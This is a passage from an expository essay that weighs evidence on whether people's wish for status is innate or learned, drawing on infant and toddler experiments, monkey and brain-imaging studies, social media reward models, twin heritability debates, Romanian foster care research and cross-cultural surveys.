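Another 64 infants saw control versions, in which a block made the same movements alone or behind the other's back, or blocks without faces slid past each other. The infants looked about equally long whichever block was larger, so the sight of a big object falling over doesn't explain the main result. *Preferring the Mighty to the Meek* (Thomas, Abramyan and colleagues, 2016) cites a replication by Pun and colleagues.

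Thomsen and colleagues doubt that American babies have seen anyone bow to a larger person, though they accept that babies may have seen an older child take a younger one's toys. To apply what they saw to blocks, babies would have to see both events as conflicts in which one side gives way. So babies seem to have some idea of dominance by about their first birthday, whether or not they learned it. Genes could more easily link a reward to an idea that forms this early, from a cue as simple as size, than to one that forms at age ten. This does less to explain how a reward could be linked to prestige, which doesn't depend on size.

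*Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants* (Mascaro and Csibra, 2012) tested whether infants expect the winner of one conflict to win the next. In one experiment, an agent pushed another out of a walled area, and then the two competed for an object. The 15-month-olds expected the same agent to win again, but the 12-month-olds did not.

Infants at both ages also failed to work out that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Mascaro and Csibra conclude that infants think of dominance as a relationship between two particular individuals and not as a property of either one. Chen Zeng and colleagues cite other experiments in which infants under one year old did infer that A should beat C. The disagreement matters because an infant who knows only that A beats B doesn't yet have a concept of standing within a group, and so can't come to value that standing. The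 concept may be developing by 15 months, since *Human Infants' Learning of Social Structures* reports that infants of that age find a circle of dominance, in which everyone loses to somebody, harder to follow than a ranking from top to bottom.

Infants also take account of who is watching. In *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access*, Pun, Birch and Baron (2022) found that infants aged 9 to 12 months expected an agent with more allies to win a conflict only if the allies could see it. A child needs a similar ability to understand reputation, which depends on what other people have seen or heard.

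Infants may understand power before they understand that skill earns deference. *Preverbal infants expect agents exhibiting counterintuitive capacities to gain access* reports that infants aged 12 to 16 months expected an agent that could do something physically impossible, such as defy gravity, to get an object that it and another agent both wanted. They did not expect this of an agent that was merely more efficient.

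None of these results favours any of the four accounts over the others. An inborn readiness to notice rank would be equally useful to a child with a dedicated status motive and to one who had to learn which people could help or hurt her.

### Toddlers who choose the winner

Thomas and colleagues tested whether toddlers like high-ranking individuals, using clay puppets in a version of Thomsen's scene. Two puppets of the same size met in the middle of a stage, backed off and tried again, until one bowed and let the other pass. An experimenter who didn't know which puppet had won then held out both and asked, "Which one do you like?" Of 22 children aged 21 to 31 months, 18 reached for the winner.

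A second experiment tested whether the children simply liked a puppet that got where it was going. One puppet stopped and bowed in the middle of the stage and the other crossed it, but they never got in each other's way. This time 11 of 21 children chose the puppet that crossed, about what we would expect by chance.

Thomas, Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Toddlers prefer those who win but not when they win by force*, extended this work to seven experiments. According to UC Irvine's *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* (2019), 20 of 23 toddlers chose a puppet that won because the other gave way. When the winner knocked its rival over, 18 of 22 chose the rival. Toddlers may distinguish rank that others accept from rank won by force, much as adults distinguish prestige from dominance. But they may have felt sorry for the fallen puppet, and a puppet might give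 way out of fear, so these results don't show that toddlers admire the winner.

Younger infants instead reached for the puppet that gave way. They showed no preference if both puppets got what they wanted without a conflict. The preference seems to change between 16 and 21 months. Studies of faces don't show an early preference for dominance either. *Toddlers’ sensitivity to dominance traits from faces* cites research in which infants of seven to eight months looked equally long at dominant and non-dominant faces, and a preliminary study in *Infants prefer a trustworthy person* found no preference.

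Children probably don't start out liking winners. That fits the association account, because by the age of two a child has had a lot of help from people who usually get their way. Thomas and colleagues suggested this in 2016, writing that children might avoid high-ranking people by default and learn to like them from good experiences with parents and older siblings. They proposed testing children who had suffered abuse or neglect. The preference could also be inborn and mature in the second year, and we can't tell from the age of the change which explanation is right.

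The puppets were also less than 13 centimetres tall, and a toddler might still avoid a dominant stranger of her own size. If toddlers chose at random, 20 or more out of 23 would pick the winner only about once in 4,000 experiments, so the result, taken alone, is unlikely to be due to chance. But the early experiments on helpers used the same reaching method and also looked convincing, until 37 laboratories failed to find the preference. The work on winners comes mostly from one group and needs a similar test.

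A toddler who reaches for the winner may want its company or protection, and the experiment doesn't test whether she wants to be the winner herself.

### Learning from people whom others watch

The puppets won their rank in a conflict. Tess wants something closer to prestige, and the most likely innate cue for prestige is how onlookers behave.

In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) tested whether young children use bystanders' attention to choose whom to copy. Children of three and four watched two adults do the same kind of thing in different ways, while bystanders looked at one adult for ten seconds and ignored the other. The children's odds of later copying the adult the bystanders had watched were more than twice their odds of copying the other.

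In a second experiment, the bystanders watched one adult use objects and the other choose foods. Children were then more likely to copy each adult in the activity the bystanders had watched her do. This makes it less likely that the bystanders had just made one adult more noticeable in general.

Children also use other signs of deference. *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* cites evidence that children of four and five judge status from who imitates whom, and that by three they use age, who makes decisions and who gets more resources. Chen Zeng and colleagues describe a study of British and Chinese children in which five-year-olds already connected prestige with being liked and dominance with being feared. The five-year-olds sometimes confused the two, but ten-year-olds almost never did.

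These findings support the theory that people evolved to find others worth learning from by watching whom others watch, although a child could also learn within three years that adults look at things worth looking at. Neither the findings nor the theory explains why Tess wants to be admired herself.

### Children's own rank

Children compete for rank from an early age. Dozens of studies reviewed by Chen Zeng and colleagues found stable dominance hierarchies in groups of children as young as two. Physical aggression peaks at ages two to three and declines from age four or five. From middle childhood, status depends less on dominance and more on prestige, probably in part because children are learning norms against bullying.

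A hierarchy can form even if nobody wants rank. Suppose two children want the same tricycle, and the stronger one keeps getting it. After a few fights, the weaker one gives up without a struggle. An observer can then record which child outranks the other, though both have thought only about the tricycle. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that toddlers who take contested toys tend to be popular playmates whom others imitate, so rank may bring more than toys. A child could learn to value rank from such benefits, as the association account requires.

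The same problem affects research on older children. Hawley and colleagues (2002) gave pairs of German children aged 8 to 11 an attractive new toy and counted a child as influential if she played with it while the other watched. Some got their way by helping and giving advice, and others did equally well by pushing, grabbing or insulting. Hawley later found that children who combined the two methods were the most successful. These findings show how children get what they want, which in the 2002 study was a toy rather than status.

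A more direct method is to ask children to choose between status and other goals. In *Developmental Changes in the Priority of Perceived Status in Childhood and Adolescence* (2010), LaFontana and Cillessen gave about a thousand people, from first grade to the end of college, a series of dilemmas in which a person could become more popular only by giving up something else, such as a friendship, an achievement or obedience to a rule. The preference for popularity rose until early adolescence and then fell.

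This is evidence about people wanting status for themselves, though it relies on what they say they would do and compares people of different ages instead of following the same children as they grow up. A young adolescent who would neglect a friend to become popular can hardly want popularity only as a way of keeping friends, so the result counts against theories in which the wish for status comes from the need to belong. It is less helpful for choosing between the four accounts. A dedicated motive might strengthen at puberty, but children of this age also often move to a larger school, where popularity may determine who sits with them at lunch, so they could be learning that popularity brings rewards.

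### Monkeys that give up juice

Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005), in *Monkeys Pay Per View*, measured how much monkeys value seeing a high-ranking individual. Thirsty male macaques could look at either of two places on a screen. Both choices gave juice, but one also showed a picture of another monkey. By changing the amounts of juice, the researchers could find the point at which a monkey was equally willing to choose either.

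The monkeys accepted less juice to see the faces of high-ranking monkeys, and looked at low-ranking ones only when offered extra juice. So a monkey's brain can treat a face as more or less rewarding according to rank, without language or schooling.

The monkeys may have valued the information. A high-ranking male can attack a subordinate or take his food, so it is useful to know where he is and what mood he is in. These monkeys were adults who had lived among others, so they could have learned this from experience. Macaques do seem to prefer high-ranking company in some situations. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that they choose allies who outrank both them and their opponents. But a monkey that gives something up to look at a superior may not want his position.

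How much juice the monkeys gave up to see a picture only partly predicted how long they looked at it. This is another reason not to treat an infant's long look as a sign of liking.

### Brain scans of reputation and rank

In *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned 19 people as they won money or learned that strangers had formed a good impression of them. Both kinds of reward activated overlapping parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives many dopamine signals. In *Know Your Place* (2008), Zink, Tong and colleagues had people play a game for money alongside simulated players they believed were real people ranked above or below them. Participants were not competing with these players, but seeing a higher-ranked player still produced more activity in areas involved in attention than seeing a lower-ranked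 one. The striatum responded about as strongly to events that could change a participant's own rank as it did to money.

The extra attention to superiors is evidence that people recognise rank, while the response to a possible change in their own rank is closer to evidence that they want it. *Media use and brain development during adolescence* reports a similar response in the striatum when children, adolescents and adults receive likes in an experimental chat room.

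Activity in these areas does not show that approval is innately rewarding, as food is, because money activates them too, and nobody is born valuing banknotes. The dopamine cells of Schultz's monkeys likewise came to respond to a learned signal for juice. A scan of an adult can therefore show that approval has value for her now, but not whether she was born with that value or learned it, since all four accounts predict the same activity. The striatum also responds to events that are surprising or important without being pleasant, so activity there does not prove pleasure.

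According to the same review, the response to acceptance is weaker in adolescents who are depressed or whose mothers often showed negative emotions towards them. Perhaps approval came with fewer good things in those families, as the association account would suggest. But mothers and children also share genes, and years of unhappiness could dull an innate response. A better test would be to scan people before and after approval stopped bringing them anything else, to see whether the response faded.

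### Learning from likes

Social media provide a record of approval that no laboratory could match, with the date of each post and the number of people who liked it. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, used such records to test whether people post the way a rat presses a lever for food. Their model weighs two costs of waiting τ days before the next post:

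cost = C/τ + R̄τ

- C is how much effort posting takes. Posting again quickly is tiring, so this cost falls as τ grows.
- R̄ is the average daily reward the person has come to expect. It makes waiting expensive, because each day without a post is a day of missed likes.

The total is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄). If C is 40 and a woman expects 10 likes a day, her best wait is two days. If she comes to expect 40 likes a day, it falls to one day. The model approaches the best wait by adjusting the wait after each post, rather than calculating it in advance.

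Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of these people used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model described the timing of posts better than one without learning. They waited about 18%, or eight hours, less between posts when their expected reward was high. Forum users waited 8% to 18% less.

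Records alone can't show that likes caused this. A gardener whose roses are in bloom, for example, has more to photograph and probably gets more likes too. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, whatever its quality. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they received fewer likes.

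This is good evidence that approval reinforces adult behaviour, even when it comes from strangers and is for a joke somebody else made. It provides little evidence about why likes are rewarding, since their value is an assumption of the model. Likes can lead to money on Instagram but are less likely to on a gardening forum, so the forum results count slightly against the idea that people want approval only for its material benefits. Researchers could test the association account by checking whether likes gradually lose their effect on people who have used the same forum for years.

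Some posting is also habit. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Georgia Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with a tendency to keep posting at the usual pace, and fitted better than Lindström's model. Frequent posters relied more on habit. So someone who posts ten times a day may care less about likes than their posting suggests, and might carry on for a while if the likes stopped. Habit could explain why some status-seeking outlasts its rewards, but not why the retired surgeon lies awake over a slight.

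Younger users in that study were more responsive to likes, though the difference was small. da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, had already fitted a similar model to the Instagram posts of 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties, with ages estimated from their accounts. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher, but individuals varied so much that, if the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult only about 52% of the time. The method is also poor at measuring individual learning rates. In tests on simulated users, its estimates correlated with the true rates at only 0.18, although it did detect the difference between the groups.

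They also ran an experiment with 194 people, who received many likes for seven minutes and then far fewer for another seven. On a scale from 1 to 100, the adolescents' mood fell by about six points and the adults' by about three. The adolescents did not slow their posting any more than the adults did. Everyone had the period with more likes first, so boredom may explain part of the fall in mood, but it would have to affect adolescents more to explain the difference between the age groups.

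Greater sensitivity in adolescence fits LaFontana and Cillessen's finding about popularity. Any of the four accounts could explain it if, at that age, either an innate response grows stronger or other teenagers' opinions have more consequences.

Testing whether people compare themselves with others would be more informative, because only the dedicated motive makes relative standing matter for its own sake. Lindström and colleagues report preliminary evidence from the forums that the likes other users receive also influence how people learn from their own. An experiment could test this by keeping the number of likes people get constant while changing how many others appear to get. If people want only approval, the change should not affect them.

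## Heritability, deprivation and cultural variation as tests

Baby mice run away from an approaching bird even if they have never seen one before. Byrnes counts this response as innate because the mice have had no chance to learn that birds are dangerous. Nobody can run the same test on the wish for status, because a child old enough to understand status has already had years of smiles, frowns and quarrels over toys to learn from.

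One test would be to find a child who had never received smiles, touch or other innate rewards along with admiration, and see whether she still wanted to be admired. Such a child would be hard to find, so researchers rely on less direct evidence from twins, children who grew up without families, and comparisons between cultures.

### Miller's critique

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *The heritability of human values* that shard theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. As he describes it, everyone inherits the same few crude rewards, and experience builds all other values from them. He thinks the theory implies that genes should matter most at birth and less as people grow up. He counters with evidence that many values, including political, religious and moral ones, are moderately heritable, and that growing up in the same family often does little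 to make people's values more alike.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that goes with differences in their genes. The usual way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people:

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

- h² is the heritability.
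- r₁ is the correlation between identical twins.
- r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins.

If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, heritability is 0.50. The other half of the variation comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error. If the correlations were 0.50 and 0.45, heritability would be 0.10, and most of the twins' resemblance would come from their shared upbringing. This calculation assumes that people do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

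Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues combined virtually all published twin studies, covering 17,804 traits, and found an average heritability of 49%. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values in most studies.

Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, asked 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 about their values. Heritability was 0.49 for a dimension running from concern for others to achievement and power, where a wish for status would be most likely to appear, and 0.34 for one running from tradition and security to openness to change. Experiences the twins did not share, together with measurement error, accounted for the rest of the variation.

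Keller and colleagues (1992) came closer to measuring the wish for status itself. They studied twins who had grown up apart and estimated the heritability of six things adults might want from work, including status. The estimates ranged from 18% for altruism to 56% for achievement.

### How a learned value can be heritable

Pope replied to Miller that he had never expected anything else. He guessed that genes explain roughly half the variation in any trait, including values, and said shard theory is about how genes have this influence. Turner had already given the example of mathematical ability, which seems to be heritable although our ancestors had little use for mathematics. Another reader pointed out that playing basketball is probably heritable too, mostly because height is.

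The same could be true of status. Suppose children value admiration only because smiles come with it, so the value each child learns is the pleasure of a smile multiplied by how often admiration brings one. Suppose also that genes make smiles twice as pleasant for half the children as for the rest. Half of each group are assigned by chance to a class where admirers smile 80% of the time, and the other half to a class where they smile 40% of the time.

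| Pleasure of a smile (inherited) | How often admiration brings a smile (luck) | Learned value of admiration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |

Here genes account for about 47% of the variation in how much children value admiration, although no gene is specific to admiration. That share would rise to 100% if admirers smiled 80% of the time in every class, and fall to zero if all the children found smiles equally pleasant. The children learn the value in the same way in all three cases, so we can't infer from heritability whether they learned it.

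Miller's argument about age has a similar problem. He points out that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, when a theory of learning might lead us to expect a fall. Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising. In his example, Alice has innate rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she never hears them in her sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to come across these ideas and like them. Byrnes also expects innate rewards to change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

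Heritability does not always rise with age. In *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, Stewart-Williams interprets the results of Polderman and colleagues as showing that genetic influence often declines. Learned values could become more or less heritable as people grow up, so neither pattern rules out learning.

Miller also rejected Turner's argument that genes cannot locate a learned concept in the brain. He wrote that genetic differences produce slightly different brains and natural selection keeps those that work better, as it did with spines and retinas, so genes never have to locate anything in an adult brain. A reader replied that Miller was talking about evolution while Turner was talking about development. Miller and Turner both accept that evolution can favour people who avoid death. They disagree about how a growing brain comes to fear death, and a twin correlation doesn't show how that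 happens.

The small effect of the family home is a bigger problem for some theories of learning. If children learned to value admiration mainly from their parents' praise, children from the same home should be more alike than their genes alone would make them. The effect may be small because nearly every family in these studies gives enough praise, or because classmates matter more than parents. Twin studies also usually compare families within one culture. If every family in a country teaches its children to respect doctors, that teaching may have a large effect on all of them, but it cannot explain why they differ.

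### Traits that everyone has

For the same reason, twin studies can miss a trait that everyone inherits. Genes make people grow two feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people with fewer than two lost one through an accident or illness. If everyone inherited an equally strong drive for status, its heritability would also be zero. A low estimate would therefore not be evidence against an innate drive, and a high one does not prove that the drive is innate.

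A more useful twin study would measure how much babies enjoy smiles and attention, and then how much the same children care about status at thirteen. If genes influenced the wish for status mostly through those early responses, that would support the learning account. Any remaining genetic influence would make a separate drive for status more plausible, though it could also come from good looks or talents that make status easier to win.

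### Children in Romanian institutions

In the early 2000s, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. Many abandoned children in Romania then lived in institutions, where staff worked in shifts and each looked after many children. The researchers randomly assigned half of a group of 136 of these children, aged between six and 31 months, to foster care. The rest stayed under the usual arrangements. Bucharest had hardly any foster families, so the project recruited and supported its own.

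Random assignment matters because families may prefer to take in healthy or friendly children, who would probably do better later even if foster care had no effect. Many children in the institutional group eventually left the institutions too. The researchers still counted them in their original group, so the results may understate the effect of foster care.

When the children were three and a half, Smyke and colleagues (2010) assessed their attachment to their main carer. A securely attached child goes to the carer for comfort and explores more confidently when the carer is there. About 49% of the children assigned to foster care were securely attached, compared with 18% of those assigned to stay in institutions and 65% of a group who had always lived with their own families.

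Foster care also affected how children responded to rewards. When Sheridan and colleagues (2018) tested the children in early adolescence, those assigned to prolonged institutional care responded less to rewards, while those assigned to foster care responded much like children who had never lived in an institution. The institutional group's weaker response helped explain why they had more symptoms of depression and more trouble with other children.

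Children who moved to foster care before the age of two were more likely to become securely attached than those who moved later. This could reflect a sensitive period, but the researchers randomised only whether children moved, not at what age. Children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution, so the harm may have come from the longer stay rather than from missing a sensitive period.

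### Learning or maturation?

These results would make sense if children learn to value their carers. A foster mother comforts the same child day after day, so her face and voice come to predict comfort. If a different member of staff comes each time, no single face predicts it well.

The deprivation findings would also make sense if attachment were innate but needed normal care to mature. Miller points out that lungs grow properly only if the air contains the right gases at the right pressure, but nobody would say that lungs learn their structure from the air. An inborn attachment system might need a regular carer in the same way. Both the learned and the innate explanations predict that deprivation does harm and that moving children early helps. Harlow's isolated monkeys, which seemed unable to form lasting bonds, also fit both explanations.

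The finding about rewards makes it even harder to tell whether the drive for admiration is learned or innate. If deprivation halved the pleasure of a smile, everything a child learned to value through smiles would be worth half as much to her. She might then care little about admiration even though she had learned about it normally. But an innate drive for admiration could also weaken if the whole reward system had developed badly.

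To separate the explanations, researchers would need to look at the specific things children come to value. If children learn these values, they should depend on what came with comfort, as with the monkey that preferred a mother without a face. If a system failed to mature, the weakness should be more general. This is difficult to study in institutions because they deprive children of many things at once, including touch, conversation and a regular carer.

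The results on attachment and rewards also do not show whether these children wanted status less than other children did. Children in institutions have little family life, but they have many other children to compete with for toys and staff attention, so they may get more practice at rivalry than an only child brought up at home.

### What earns status in 14 countries

*Human Status Criteria* (Buss, Durkee and colleagues, 2020) reported what 2,751 people in 14 countries thought would raise or lower someone's status and reputation. The countries included Brazil, China, Eritrea, Germany and Zimbabwe. Participants rated up to 240 acts, characteristics and events from −4 to +4.

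| Raises status | Average | Lowers status | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a trusted group member | 3.05 | Being known as a thief | −3.30 |
| Being intelligent | 2.96 | Being unclean or dirty | −2.96 |
| Getting into a prestigious university | 2.95 | Being stupid | −2.71 |
| Being an exceptional leader | 2.80 | Having a sexually transmitted disease | −2.70 |

Ratings from the 14 countries agreed closely. Buss and colleagues asked additional groups of Americans to rate the items for status alone or reputation alone, and these ratings correlated with those from each country at 0.73 to 0.95.

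This agreement may exaggerate how similar cultures are. Most participants were in their early twenties, and a university place probably matters more to them than to an old farmer. Most of the items came from American students. Researchers added others after talking to people who knew other cultures, but the list could still leave out things that earn respect only in a few places.

Agreement also depends on how broadly we describe what people admire. One society may respect hunters, another doctors and a third people who start businesses. Buss and colleagues suggest all three might count as people who can provide something others value. That would make the standard universal, but the broader the description, the less guidance it gives a young person, who would still have to learn whether to practise with a bow or study anatomy.

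Pride shows a similar mixture of shared and local standards. In ten farming, fishing and other communities in places such as Nigeria, Mauritius, Siberia, China and Japan, the things people felt proud of closely matched what others in their own community valued, with an average correlation of 0.66. The match with what people in the other communities valued was weaker, at 0.29.

### A shared motive or a shared situation?

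Buss and colleagues explain the shared standards by evolution. They argue that natural selection favoured minds that respected trustworthy, knowledgeable people, because such people were useful to our ancestors. But people in all 14 countries could have learned similar standards from similar experiences. Trustworthy, knowledgeable people are still useful everywhere, and anyone whose neighbour has stolen from them has a reason to think less of thieves.

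The survey asked what earns status, not whether people want it. Even if people everywhere want status, they could want it because their living conditions are alike. A researcher behind a survey of social motives says in PsyPost's *Massive study spanning 42 countries reveals some surprising similarities in human psychology* that people around the world face the same challenges, including gaining status.

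A comparison between societies would be more informative if status brought large benefits in some and very few in others. If people learn to want status for its benefits, they should want it less where it brings fewer. If the drive is innate, the desire should vary less between societies, although people might express it in different ways.

### Byrnes's argument from sameness and difference

Byrnes thinks two facts suggest an innate drive for status. People want status in every culture, so the desire can't be just a local custom. Also, some people want it much more than others in the same culture, even though they can all see that it is useful.

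He made the second half of this argument in a debate with Cannell, who traces the wish for status to a general drive for control. If people wanted status only because it helps them get other things, Byrnes wrote, it would be strange for the strength of the wish to depend on their genes and sex but hardly at all on their upbringing or intelligence. He said he was "pretty sure" of these patterns but gave no figures. Cannell replied that genes could affect the wish indirectly. For example, a child whose genes made them more curious about the world and less interested in controlling it might grow up to care less about status.

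One could object that Byrnes sees evidence of a drive for status both in everybody wanting it and in some people wanting it more than others. It is then unclear what he would accept as evidence against such a drive.

This objection is partly unfair, because the similarity is between cultures and the differences are between individuals. People get hungry in every country, and some people in each country have bigger appetites than others. Byrnes's argument could also have failed. He would have to reconsider it if anthropologists found a society where hardly anyone cared about status, or if adopted children resembled their adoptive parents in how much they cared about it, and resembled their biological parents no more than they resembled strangers.

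But the two facts don't favour an innate drive for status over a value learned through innate rewards. If people in every culture smile at those they admire, children everywhere could learn to enjoy admiration, as in the table of smiles above. If some children inherit a stronger liking for smiles, they will learn to enjoy admiration more. Byrnes's argument works better against the idea that status is a local custom, or that people want it only because they have calculated that it is useful.

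Evidence from the brain might do more to settle the matter. Injecting a particular chemical messenger into the brain can make an animal hungry, which is good evidence that hunger has its own innate circuit. Byrnes said he knew of no part of the hypothalamus or brainstem that makes people feel high-status when stimulated, and asked whether anyone else did.
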